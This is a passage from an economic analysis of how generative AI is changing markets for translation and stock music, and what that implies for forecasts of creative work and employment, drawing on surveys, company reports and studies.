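Freelance translators who choose to use AI themselves keep the time it saves if they still charge clients the full rate. That may not last, because clients who learn about the saving can ask for the lower rate. Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators and surveyed 268 who already used generative AI, almost 78% of them mainly to work faster. Those who relied on it heavily for the expert parts of the job tended to feel worse about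 their profession. Mao and Zheng left out 84 people who didn't use the tools, so their results can't show how common AI use is among translators. Earlier surveys that they cite put adoption among professional translators at between 13.5 and 37%.

### Subtitles and bulk commercial text

Post-editing has gone furthest in work that agencies buy in large volumes. The 70% cut in subtitling is the largest in this evidence, though it comes from one translator's account of one agency. The Financial Times also reports that more companies now skip the human check because they are satisfied with the machine translation.

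If that becomes common, bulk translation will have lost its human workers in two stages. Agencies first cut the price of each job, and then stopped commissioning some of the jobs. During the first stage, a researcher could have detected the loss by tracking rates but not by counting contracts.

Volume and pay can also move in opposite directions. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites the 2026 European Language Industry Survey, which found growing business in entertainment, arts and culture. Subtitlers, who serve part of that sector, describe falling rates. Cheaper translation may have led producers to subtitle programmes they would once have left in one language. The weak-bundle model allows for such growth, but Čermoch would need more than three times as many minutes of video to make up for the cut in pay.

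### Legal, medical and government work

Despite the higher stakes, the translation of contracts and official documents has not obviously held out against AI longer than other translation work. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts between Spanish, English and Estonian told the Financial Times that agencies in her field cut rates per word by about half when they introduced post-editing. That cut is smaller than Čermoch's but large for specialised work.

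The Belgian data are less clear. Law was the most common specialism, named by 39% of the respondents who gave one, and healthcare was second. But Girletti and Lefer don't report rates by subject, so it's unclear from their averages whether rates for contracts and medical reports fell.

Clients who hired a translator directly paid an average of €0.13 a word for English into French, 44% more than agencies paid. Of 70 people who gave details of their post-editing, 80% did it for agencies and 16% for direct clients. In 2024, the better-paid part of the Belgian market had hardly moved to post-editing. This supports the claim that automation begins with lower-paid work, but the reason may be that agencies already had the software and staff for it, unlike a law firm that needs ten contracts translated a year. Some direct clients may since have started using a chatbot without hiring anyone to check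 the draft.

Public institutions began automating translation early. According to the magazine Eurozine, the European Commission spent more on translation technology and recruited fewer translators as a result, and post-editing became a crucial part of its staff's work. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the country's major employer of translators, has announced that it will cut 25% of its workforce by 2030, Bowker and Rodrigues report. These institutions translate laws and official decisions, where mistakes can have serious consequences, and the work is far from the commodity tier.

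Governments have also long been interested in machine translation. Frey recounts that it attracted attention during the Cold War because reading Russian scientific documents in English had strategic value. These documents were far more specialised than product listings.

The buyer's formula explains why such institutions might go first. They buy so much translation that the cost of setting up a system is small per page. They employ their own translators, so checking is easy to arrange. They have also published the same texts in several languages for decades, which gave developers ideal training material. A small company with one patent to translate has none of these advantages, though it may lose less from an error.

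An Irish-language translator describes the reverse case in *The Art of Translation reduced to Data*. She calls her position rather privileged, because Irish became a full official language of the European Union in 2022, which created a sudden need for translators. Developers also have less Irish text than French text to train models on. So translators working on the same regulation in Irish and in French could have quite different prospects, for reasons unrelated to the price or risk of the job. Her advantage could disappear as more Irish text becomes available, some of it produced by the translators now doing that work.

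Some lost contracts have causes other than AI. CIOL, a British professional body for linguists, points out that cuts to the US aid agency USAID massively reduced translation for international development. It also cites the research firm Slator's estimate that growth across about 300 language companies would be flat in 2025. Budget pressure may also partly explain the Canadian cuts.

### What Quebec's translators report

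The 2026 Canadian survey shows how established professionals see this change. In November and December 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take part. About 500 started the questionnaire and 175 finished it. Most translated from English into French, 92% were certified, and almost half had more than 20 years' experience.

The translators surveyed generally agreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and many reported losing work. Asked whether AI was making them think of leaving the profession, 29.4% said yes and 17.8% were undecided. Of the 48 who could supervise students, 27% were no longer willing to and another 21% were less willing than before.

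Translators upset about AI had more reason to spend 45 minutes on the survey, and those who had already left the association were not invited. English and French are also among the languages that machines handle best, and respondents who are thinking of leaving may not leave. Still, most respondents are experienced and hold a recognised qualification, so they should be the last affected if automation starts with cheap work.

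Many of these translators also do general translation, the most common field they listed. A certified translator with 25 years' experience may therefore be losing work on ordinary business letters, just as established freelance writers lose $50 articles. Bowker and Rodrigues's published results don't break down the lost work by document type.

In a 2025 British survey, post-editing made up an average of 23.5% of translators' work, and the more of it they did, the less fair they considered their pay. In Belgium, the average was 27% among translators who offered it. Most professional translators in both countries still spent most of their time on other work.

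### Popular fiction and literary novels

Publishers have begun to separate commercial from literary fiction when deciding what to translate with AI. In late 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced that it would use AI to translate what it called commercial fiction. It said it would ask authors for permission and have one editing phase, according to Latin American Literature Today. The people who edit these books are post-editors, and the publisher's more literary titles presumably stay with translators.

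Here a single buyer divided the same kind of work into two tiers and automated the lower one first. Long novels need consistent characters and voice, so translating them should be hard to automate in either tier. The publisher probably thinks readers of romances and thrillers will tolerate flatter prose. That could be a mistake, since a failed joke matters as much in a comic thriller as in a prize-winning novel.

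Experimental evidence supports keeping human translators for literary titles, at least when the alternative is older software. Guerberof Arenas, a translation researcher at the University of Groningen (2025), gave participants a work by Kurt Vonnegut in three versions, in Catalan and Dutch: a human translation, a machine translation, and a combination of the two. The human version scored significantly higher for creativity. The result for the combined version is more worrying for translators, because it suggests that an editor who starts from a literal draft can't easily produce what a good translator would have written. The machine translation came from a neural system trained on literary texts. Today's language models are much better at offering several versions of a pun, so a publisher deciding now would need a new experiment.

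Falling rates for cheap translation can also hurt premium translation, even if publishers keep commissioning it. The Irish translator finds her work for a small feminist cooperative much more satisfying than the agency jobs she takes to supplement it. If agencies halve their rates, translators like her may have to give up the more satisfying work as well. A publisher might then find fewer translators available for a difficult novel and try AI for that too.

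### Did cheap work go first?

Judged by type of task, the automation of translation mostly did begin in low-margin commodity segments. Buyers cut back on routine translation from 2016 and on creative adaptation only after 2022. Agencies moved to post-editing before direct clients did, and one publisher chose to automate popular fiction before literary novels. If individual translators' accounts are typical, rates also fell further for bulk work, by 70% in subtitling compared with about half in legal and financial texts.

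Automation did not consistently reach low-stakes documents first. The European Commission and the Canadian government handle some of the most consequential documents in the trade, yet the Commission's translators became post-editors while many Belgian companies were still paying for full translations. Institutional work resembles low-priced translation in its volume, repetition and large stock of earlier translations.

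Most premium translation outside literature probably still carries a human translator's name but sells for less than it used to. This fits the theory of commoditization better than the idea that automation climbs from cheap work to expensive work, leaving expensive work unaffected until software is good enough to replace the translator. But the evidence is a handful of interviews and small surveys, and it provides little information about the very best-paid specialists, who seldom work through agencies.

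### Records that would date the change

Translation agencies already hold most of the necessary data, including what each client paid, what the translator received, the subject, the languages and whether the job was translation or post-editing. Researchers could sort jobs by their price in 2021, then find out when each group moved to post-editing and when clients stopped paying for a human check. Changes in the gap between the client's price and the translator's pay would also show who kept the saving. If agencies kept it, the fall in translators' rates overstates how much cheaper translation has become for buyers.

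Translation software can record how much of each draft the translator changes. If that share fell close to zero for contracts, clients would have little reason to keep paying for the check, and legal translators would probably be next to lose the work altogether. The share might fall before rates did. A drop might not mean better drafts, though, because tired translators on low pay also change less.

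The surveys need to follow the same people over time. Girletti and Lefer could return to their respondents, including any who have left the trade, and ask for rates by subject as well as by language. That would show whether specialists lost their premium or only the general work they did alongside their specialist work.

The European Commission could settle the question about high-stakes work by publishing how many pages it translated, post-edited and sent to freelancers each year since 2015, with separate counts for laws, reports and web pages. Researchers could then see whether legislation moved to post-editing before or after the routine material. Comparing the Irish and French versions of the same laws would separate the effect of the stakes from that of the language.

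## Stock music: quality, rights and listeners' preferences

Many translators kept their work at lower pay because clients still wanted someone to correct the machine's draft. Background music rarely needs correcting, so if a generated track suits a video, the video's maker can use it as it is, and a music library loses the sale. More expensive tiers of stock music may be safer, but people disagree about why.

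Some expect buyers to keep paying for human-made production music and commissioned scores only while AI music sounds worse. Others think buyers will keep paying because the rights are secure and some listeners want music made by people. The difference matters for forecasting because a better model can close a gap in quality but can't settle a copyright dispute or give a song a human author.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

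In a blind test that the French streaming service Deezer commissioned in November 2025, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), a company announcement. Tossing a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate is worse than guessing. Perhaps the songs were unusually misleading, or "don't know" counted as a wrong answer. The test shows that good AI songs can pass for human ones, but it doesn't establish that most do.

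Knowing where a song came from doesn't seem to lower listeners' ratings of it either. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) summarises three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. Asked in general terms, 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music, but within 60 seconds of listening, they rated an AI song as highly as one labelled "human-made". They remained 15 to 25% less willing to endorse AI music, for example by sharing it or exploring the artist.

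Human composers may still be better at evoking a particular emotion, which is much of what a film-maker pays for. The MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* reports that human-composed music evoked the intended emotions more effectively, even when listeners said they preferred AI music. One of the two researchers works for a wellness-music company, which may benefit from that result. If this quality gap is real, newer models could close it.

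### Half of the uploads, hardly any of the listening

Poor sound is probably not the only reason AI songs fail, because few of those that pass a blind test seem to find listeners. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but they account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Wendel reports that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, usually meaning that bots had played the songs to collect royalties. Without the fraud, AI's share could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45%.

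Apple Music has a similar imbalance. In April 2026 its vice president Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks it received were entirely AI-made, but that these got less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. The Ankler gave almost the same figures in August. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a higher estimate, but it covers all releases that used AI, presumably including songs where a person did most of the work.

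These figures don't prove that listeners reject AI music. Deezer keeps it out of recommendations, and Spotify, with over 30% of the market, has said it will do the same for AI artists. Most new songs by people also get few plays, because they compete with decades of older music. A fair test would compare AI and human songs released in the same week.

Many people also have AI songs without knowing it. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had none, according to Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026). But the 57% could reflect a very small share of AI songs. If everyone had 500 songs and one song in 590 were AI-made, 57% of people would have at least one.

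AI uploads have probably cost recording artists little so far. Spotify and Apple Music pay artists according to their share of all streams (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). If AI tracks get 0.5% of plays, an artist who would have earned $1,000 loses about $5, plus any money that goes to fraud the services miss.

A few AI acts have real audiences. Xania Monet, an invented singer, had 117 million US streams by late February 2026, according to *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026), a report by the entertainment-data company Luminate. The poet Telisha Jones writes the lyrics and turns them into songs with Suno, the largest AI song generator. Schomer notes that several AI acts became popular just after Suno improved its model in 2025. That suggests poor quality had been holding them back, although playlists and recommendations may also have helped.

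### What listeners object to

Luminate asked 1,420 American music listeners in late 2025 how they felt about AI in the songs they hear. More were uncomfortable than comfortable with each use the survey covered.

| Use of AI | Comfortable | Indifferent | Uncomfortable | Net comfort, May 2025 | Net comfort, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentals | 29% | 30% | 42% | −4 | −13 |
| Lyrics | 26% | 29% | 45% | −11 | −19 |
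| New song composed by AI | 24% | 30% | 46% | −13 | −22 |
| New song with an AI voice | 24% | 27% | 49% | −17 | −25 |
| New song in a human artist's style | 23% | 27% | 50% | −16 | −27 |

Stock music is mostly instrumental, which is the use that bothers people least. The net figure for instrumentals still fell by nine points in about six months, roughly as much as the figures for other uses.

Opinion of AI music may have stopped falling, though. Net interest (the share of people AI music would attract minus the share it would put off) fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. But it had already reached −20% in September, when 44% were less interested and 24% more interested, according to Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026). In the Deezer survey, the share of streaming users who wanted to filter out AI music fell from 45% to 41%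 in a year. Deezer sells AI-detection software, so it had no reason to play down listeners' concerns.

Listeners' objections have little influence on stock music because listeners don't buy it. Someone watching a cooking video didn't choose the background track and usually can't tell who made it. Objections matter more when people follow a particular musician. In the Deezer survey, 54% said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept AI in production, mixing or mastering. Devoted fans therefore give a singer protection that better software won't remove and that anonymous composers of library tracks lack.

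### Who answers a copyright claim?

Music libraries such as Epidemic Sound and Artlist sell subscriptions to video makers, as do AI services such as Suno. The libraries and the AI services differ in what happens if someone claims to own the music.

Video platforms such as YouTube compare the audio of new videos with a database of registered recordings. A match can divert the video's advertising income to whoever registered the recording. Epidemic Sound owns all the rights to its more than 55,000 tracks, so it can drop a claim against a subscriber. It also collects royalties when people use its music without a licence, according to Epidemic Sound's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

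In 2024, Suno gave paying subscribers ownership of their songs but disclosed nothing about its training data and didn't check its output, according to PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). A subscriber could therefore own a song that resembled someone else's. A smaller service, Jen, had trained its model on licensed catalogues. The legal risk is real, since a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics, both in training and in its software's output.

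Suppose a music library costs $15 a month and an AI service costs $10, so switching saves $60 a year. A cooking channel that would lose $300 to a copyright claim should switch only if AI adds less than one claim every five years. A hobbyist who earns nothing from videos can switch immediately and save $5 a month. Both pay the library the same price, so in this example the cost of a claim determines who leaves first.

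The subscription may also be the smaller part of the cost. Epidemic Sound says that choosing and fitting music for a one-to-three-minute video can take up to five hours. At $20 an hour that is $100, so saving time could attract video makers to AI more than saving $5. But in November 2025 the company launched Studio, an AI tool that assembles a draft soundtrack from human-made music in seconds. If it works as described, a library can match much of the speed of an AI service and still own the rights.

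### AI services are buying the missing rights

Epidemic Sound argues that large customers need "legal certainty that AI-only providers cannot offer". It has an interest in customers believing this, and AI companies are already trying to provide that certainty. In July and August 2025, ElevenLabs licensed training data from the publisher Kobalt, from Merlin, which represents independent labels, and from SourceAudio, which distributes production music. A library's legal advantage will shrink if customers accept such licences as sufficient.

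The big record companies' agreements with song generators may help stock music libraries at first. Universal and Warner settled their lawsuits against Udio in late 2025, and Warner also settled with Suno. Udio will stop users from downloading songs, so video makers won't be able to use them. Suno will allow only paying subscribers to download songs, cap the number of downloads, and charge for extra ones. Both companies must retrain their models on licensed music alone, which Schomer says could make the results worse.

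In March 2026 Universal was still suing Suno, and Sony was suing both services. Licensed training can lead to disputes too. The musician Jerry Anders sued Stability AI and the stock-music library AudioSparx in December 2025, alleging infringement of his recordings and compositions. Contracts and court rulings can remove the protection that rights give libraries, but better software alone doesn't. The timing of those contracts and rulings has little to do with the quality of the models.

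### The forecast for 2028

In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, forecast that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. These societies collect royalties for songwriters and composers when broadcasters, venues and streaming services use their work. In *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), CISAC used the figure to call for stronger legal protection.

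The consulting firm PMP Strategy produced the forecast. It estimated the size of each part of the music market in 2023, projected it to 2028, and chose a share that AI would take in each part. It also chose a rate of loss for each source of royalty income. For both, it drew on workshops and more than 50 interviews with people in the industry, many of them from authors' societies. The shares are therefore informed guesses by people with an interest in the result rather than estimates from sales data.

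PMP expected AI music to take about 20% of revenue on traditional streaming services in 2028 and 57% of spending on music for business use. PMP's summary rounds the second figure to "around 60%" of music libraries' revenue, but the 57% also covers social media, shops and brands.

PMP's streaming forecast has so far been much too high. PMP expected AI music to replace human work worth 5% of streaming revenue in 2025, but Apple put AI's share of listening below 0.5% in 2026. AI's share on Deezer is 1 to 3%, but most of that may be fraud, for which Deezer pays no royalties. AI listening on Apple Music would have to grow about 40-fold to reach 20%.

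Libraries' losses are harder to check, because a customer who starts generating music disappears from their accounts. Rising royalties wouldn't disprove the forecast either, since PMP compares 2028 with a world without AI. Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators* reported the response of Roberto Neri of the Ivors Academy, which represents British songwriters, that songwriters and media composers could lose nearly a quarter of their income. His statement repeats the forecast and adds no new evidence about composers' earnings.

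### What Epidemic Sound has sold

Epidemic Sound's revenue grew by 29% in 2024, then fell from SEK 1,921 million to SEK 1,828 million in 2025, though it rose by 3% at constant exchange rates, according to the company's *Epidemic Group publishes 2025 Annual and Sustainability Report* (2026). The company blamed the strong krona and a large platform that changed how it shares royalties. The krona can't explain the low growth at constant exchange rates. Increased competition from AI may have contributed, though the company doesn't say so.

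Its description of 2025 credits "solid growth" to business customers and doesn't mention growth among individual creators. That would fit the claim that cheap work is automated first, because individuals usually buy the cheaper plans. But sales then recovered. At constant exchange rates, revenue rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, with growth in both groups, and by 14% in the second quarter, also with growth in both. Those figures imply growth of about 6% in the first quarter.

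Shutterstock's image sales fell by almost a fifth while Epidemic Sound was recovering. Automatic copyright checks may explain some of the difference, since video platforms routinely check music but few websites check pictures. Epidemic Sound's figures don't show whether sales of library subscriptions grew, because they also include sound effects, new AI tools, a record label for mood music and companies it has bought.

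Epidemic Sound is also too small to test PMP's forecast. PMP projected that AI music for business use would be worth about €5 billion in 2028, which implies a total market of nearly €9 billion. Epidemic Sound's 2025 revenue was worth roughly €165 million, or about 2% of that total.

### From shop music to film scores

PMP expected AI to spread fastest in background music for shops, restaurants and social media videos. Meta has offered people who post on its platforms a free sound library since 2017, so AI music can't win those users on price, only by fitting their videos better. Authors' societies' income from live and background music grew by 9.6% to €3.5 billion, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025*. But this figure is for 2024 and includes concerts, which could hide a fall in income from music for shops.

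Television and advertising offer slightly better evidence. GEMA, the German authors' society, reported lower income from the advertising market in 2025, though gains in live music and online more than offset this and other declines. It called 2025 a difficult year for the economy, and companies that advertise less also pay less for music. AI could have contributed to the drop, but GEMA's totals don't separate its effect from that of the economy. A generator can't give an advertiser the associations of a famous song, and imitating the singer is the use of AI that Luminate's respondents disliked most.

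The evidence is weakest for **commissioned scores**. PMP expected AI to replace some commissions for cheaper series and video games, but not for high-budget projects that want famous composers. Automation would then start with low-budget work and move up until it reached projects that want a famous name. No count of commissions supports or contradicts this forecast. The limit seems plausible for films that advertise their composer, but less so for television dramas with well-paid, little-known composers, whom viewers wouldn't miss.

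Studies of freelance platforms can't supply the missing evidence. The exposure scores that Siddiq and Zhang used rate both audio production and graphic design as unexposed, so composers would be in the comparison group.

### Royalty statements and sales by customer

Epidemic Sound and Artlist could test whether cheap work went first by reporting subscription revenue since 2022 separately for individuals, small businesses and large companies, excluding revenue from acquisitions and AI tools. If individuals left after each improvement in Suno and large companies stayed, it would be clear that cheap work went first. To learn why, the libraries would also have to ask departing customers whether they had worried about copyright claims.

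Composers' royalty statements could show what happened in better-paid work. Broadcasters give authors' societies a cue sheet for each programme, listing every piece of music, its length and its composer. Researchers could sort programmes by budget and count the minutes of commissioned music, library music and music with no registered composer. If minutes without a composer grew first in cheap daytime programmes and later in expensive drama, that would suggest AI was spreading from low-budget to high-budget programmes. Researchers should use the cue sheets to date the change, because royalties often arrive many months after a broadcast. They should also ask composers for their upfront fees, which royalty statements leave out.

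A library could separate the effects of quality and rights more quickly with an experiment. It would offer business customers the same AI tracks at the same price, but promise only half of the customers that it would pay for any copyright claim. If the promise greatly increased sales, fear of claims would be holding buyers back.

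## What the order implies for economic forecasts

Buyers have cut back on cheap human work in freelance writing, stock images and translation, but no one has yet measured a similar decline in stock music. Trends in more expensive work vary more across these markets and matter most to forecasters.

| Market | When cheap work began to fall | How far it fell | Has dearer work followed? | Strength of the evidence |
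|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writing | Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Posts for writing, coding and similar jobs fell 21% relative to manual work | Partly: higher-priced freelancers began losing their lead in 2025, but private commissions leave no record | Fairly strong for cheap work, weak for dearer work |
| Stock images | December 2022, on one large platform | Sales of human-made pictures fell 32% relative to brand-name subjects; Shutterstock's downloads fell 19% in the latest year | Mixed: advertising agencies buy less, large companies and newsrooms buy more | Strong for cheap pictures, mixed for premium ones |
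| Translation | 2016, for routine text | New projects on online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release | Yes: creative adaptation fell after 2022, and so did pay for some legal and financial work | Good on the order of tasks, weak on pay |
| Stock music | No measured fall | Epidemic Sound's sales grew 10% in the first half of 2026 | Unknown | Very weak |

The percentages count different things (posts, sales and projects), so they can't rank the markets by how badly AI has hit them.

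### When cheap work gives early warning

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing a forecaster wants to predict. Sales of cheap creative work would be one if more expensive work followed after a fairly steady delay, but so far the delay has varied too much to predict when expensive work will fall. Creative translation followed routine translation after about six years. On Upwork, higher-priced freelancers started losing their lead about two years after posts for simple writing fell. In stock images there may have been no delay, since Getty's sales to advertising agencies were already falling when Shutterstock had barely begun to lose subscribers.

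Falling sales of cheap work are most useful as a warning about more expensive work when that work is a harder version of the same thing. A $300 article needs more research and judgement than a $50 one, but a client can give both to the same software, and each better model narrows the difference. When buyers pay for proof of origin, as they do with news photographs, a better model changes nothing. Forecasters can therefore ask, for each more expensive tier, whether a better model would remove the buyer's reason for paying more. Falling sales of generic office photographs are a warning only for the tiers where it would.

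The cause of the fall also matters. For example, iStock's loss of search traffic is no reason to expect companies with annual contracts to leave Getty.

Failure rates should give earlier warning than sales, because buyers switch only once the extra risk of using AI has dropped far enough. Forecasters could track how much translators change machine drafts, or how often people can tell a generated picture from a real one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that US adults correctly identified pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025 the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such a test could have shown a buyer that generated pictures were becoming good enough for a blog, but it doesn't measure the risk of copying a trademark, which matters more for a national campaign.

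### A two-year forecast under each position

Suppose buyers in a creative market spent $100 million last year: $40 million on cheap work, $45 million on the middle tier and $15 million on the top. Spending on cheap work has since fallen by 20%, to $32 million, so the total is now $92 million. The three positions lead to different forecasts for the next two years. The rates below are illustrative.

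- **Cheap work first.** The cheap tier loses another 20% in each year. The middle tier starts to lose 20% a year in the second year, and the top tier loses nothing.
- **Skilled workers lose most.** The cheap tier stops shrinking, because novices with AI tools keep selling to it. Clients order as many middle and top jobs as before but pay 20% less for them each year.
- **Features set the order.** AI takes jobs with simple briefs and low stakes, whatever their price. These made up half of the original cheap tier and a fifth of each of the others, and buyers replace the remaining ones at an even pace over the two years.

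| Spending, in millions | Now | Cheap work first | Skilled workers lose most | Features set the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tier | $32.0 | $20.5 | $32.0 | $20.0 |
| Middle tier | $45.0 | $36.0 | $28.8 | $36.0 |
| Top tier | $15.0 | $15.0 | $9.6 | $12.0 |
| Total | $92.0 | $71.5 | $70.4 | $68.0 |

The three totals are within $3.5 million of each other, although the positions differ on who loses the money. A forecaster could predict total spending correctly but be wrong about why it fell.

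The delay between tiers changes the total more than the choice of position does. If cheap work is automated first but the middle tier is unaffected for the full two years, the total is $80.5 million instead of $71.5 million. Evidence that narrowed the range of likely delays would therefore improve this forecast more than evidence about which position is right.

Forecasters can learn the most from the middle tier in the first year, provided they record the number of jobs separately from the fee for the same kind of job. Watching the cheap tier closely wouldn't help much, because it ends at about $20 million whether price or features set the order.

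| Middle tier after one year | Number of jobs | Fee for the same job | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap work first | No change | No change | $45.0m |
| Skilled workers lose most | No change | −20% | $36.0m |
| Features set the order | −10%, all of them simple jobs | No change | $40.5m |

An average fee for the whole tier isn't enough, because it rises when simple jobs disappear. If automation moves up the tiers faster than the example assumes, the number of middle-tier jobs will fall in the first year under two of the positions. The forecaster would then need to sort jobs of the same price by complexity. Losses among the complex jobs would suggest that automation follows price, while losses only among the simple ones would suggest that it follows the features of the work.

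Lower fees might also bring in more orders. In the case where skilled workers lose most, clients pay 36% less for each middle or top job after two years. If they responded by ordering 56% more of these jobs, total spending would still be $92 million.

### Why creative markets barely register in national figures

These markets are tiny compared with the US economy. Getty and Shutterstock together took in just under $2 billion worldwide in 2025. Even if all of that counted as American output, it would be less than 0.01% of US gross domestic product, which is about $30 trillion. Frey estimated that the United States missed out on 28,000 translator jobs over 13 years, while Fortune (2026) reported that US employers cut 23,000 jobs in July 2026 alone.

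Creative work therefore matters to a national forecast mainly as evidence about other work, and its percentages don't apply directly to that work. Suppose 30 of a country's 100 workers work in offices and spend a fifth of their time on short, self-contained tasks like the ones freelancers sell. Those tasks take up the time of six workers. If AI takes over 30% of them, it saves the time of 1.8 workers, or 2.4 hours of each office worker's 40-hour week. No one loses a job over that, but an employer might not replace the next person who leaves.

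### Artists' earnings and employment

US data on artists show little damage so far. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations that are more exposed to language models with less exposed ones, using federal data from 2017 to 2024. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, also by Makridis, puts exposure at about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

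Earnings in the more exposed occupations kept pace with those in other occupations. The estimates were slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The employment results were less clear, because some comparisons showed weaker growth in the exposed occupations in 2023. If AI were to hurt artists, the harm might appear first in employment, since employers can stop hiring sooner than they can cut pay.

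Artists in exposed occupations also worked longer hours from 2022 onwards. Their earnings rose modestly in 2023, and part of that gain faded in 2024 while hours stayed high, so some may now earn less per hour. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain most of that year's increase in hours. The end of the pandemic also complicates the comparison, because dancers and actors lost work when theatres closed and got it back when they reopened. That would have made employment in the less exposed occupations grow faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

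The study can't test whether cheap work is automated first, because it compares whole occupations. An illustrator who sells $20 logos and one who paints book covers fall into the same average. An illustrator who leaves to drive a van drops out of that average, which could keep average earnings steady while the occupation shrinks. The data also end in 2024, before most of the shift towards lower-priced freelancers on Upwork. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Makridis calls the results "somewhat positive" and cautions that they describe the early days of the technology.

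### Companies that spend on AI have been hiring

Ramp's payment records show companies abandoning freelance platforms, but a second study using the same kind of records, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), found that heavy users of AI had taken on more employees. The study matched Ramp's data for 21,559 US companies to staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. It counted a company as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, then ranked adopters by their early spending per employee.

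The top third spent an average of $33.67 a month per employee. Over the next two years their headcount was 10.2% higher than at similar companies that had not yet adopted, and their entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. The gap was about 2% after three months and 32% after eighteen. The other two-thirds spent an average of $2.78 per employee and showed no clear change.

The growth may have caused the AI spending, or something else may have caused both. A start-up that has just raised money is likely to buy software and hire people in the same year. Venture capital had backed 34% of adopters, compared with 9.5% of companies that never adopted. Comparing earlier adopters with later ones deals with much of this problem, but perhaps not all. Kharazian and colleagues checked eleven months before adoption, and in three of them the heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from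 the comparison group's.

The result also covers only 1,664 heavy spenders, which averaged about 27 employees, so a 10.2% gain means fewer than three extra people at a firm of that size. Only the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies, had a statistically clear gain. Arts and entertainment had the lowest adoption rate of any sector, at 11.3%, compared with 53.7% in information. The study is therefore weak evidence about creative employers.

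Other evidence on employment is less encouraging. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings could be right, since small software companies might hire juniors while larger employers stop. In a global survey by S&P Global, the share of companies reporting job losses from AI over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. This comparison gives a firm that lost one job the same weight as one that added a hundred.

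According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), 78% of US companies already use AI, and their executives said it had changed productivity and employment little so far. They expected it to raise productivity by 2.25% and cut headcount by 1.2% over the next three years. That expected cut is far smaller than the 20 to 50% fall in online demand for writing and translation.

### How contract work can fall while payrolls hold

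A company can replace a freelancer with AI without changing its headcount. Suppose it pays a freelancer $1,000 a month for four blog posts. When the contract ends, its marketing manager drafts each month's posts with AI in an afternoon. The freelancer has lost $12,000 a year, the manager has slightly more to do, and the company's payroll is the same.

The manager keeps the job because drafting posts is a small part of it, while the freelancer sold only the posts, under a contract that could lapse at no cost.

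National statistics are slow to show freelancers' losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Makridis used cover salaried jobs and leave out the self-employed. Household surveys include freelancers, but one who has lost half her clients still counts as employed. Her loss would appear only in the earnings data, and only if the survey included enough people like her.

Spending on freelance platforms was also too small to affect hiring much. Based on the spending shares Stevens found, a company that spends $1 million a year would have cut its payments to these platforms from $6,600 to $1,400. The $5,200 saved is less than a tenth of what a typical employee costs a year. The same company would now spend $28,500 on AI, more than five times the saving, so most of its AI budget must be for work that platform freelancers never did.

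Ramp is right that substitution in individual companies doesn't imply job losses across the economy. But its data on freelance spending can't show that AI will create more roles than it destroys, as it predicts. The companies that hired more after adopting AI may have taken customers, and therefore jobs, from competitors that didn't adopt it.

### How fast could the gap between tiers close?

AI is quickly becoming cheaper, which might shorten the delay between automating cheap work and automating premium work. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test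 of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question.

The newest abilities become cheaper fastest. Their cost falls by about 66% a quarter at first, and the decline slows after two years, according to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese press article about the estimates. The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving one set of mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year, while the cost of solving another fell 3.23-fold. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) explains that the five benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. None tests writing, design or translation.

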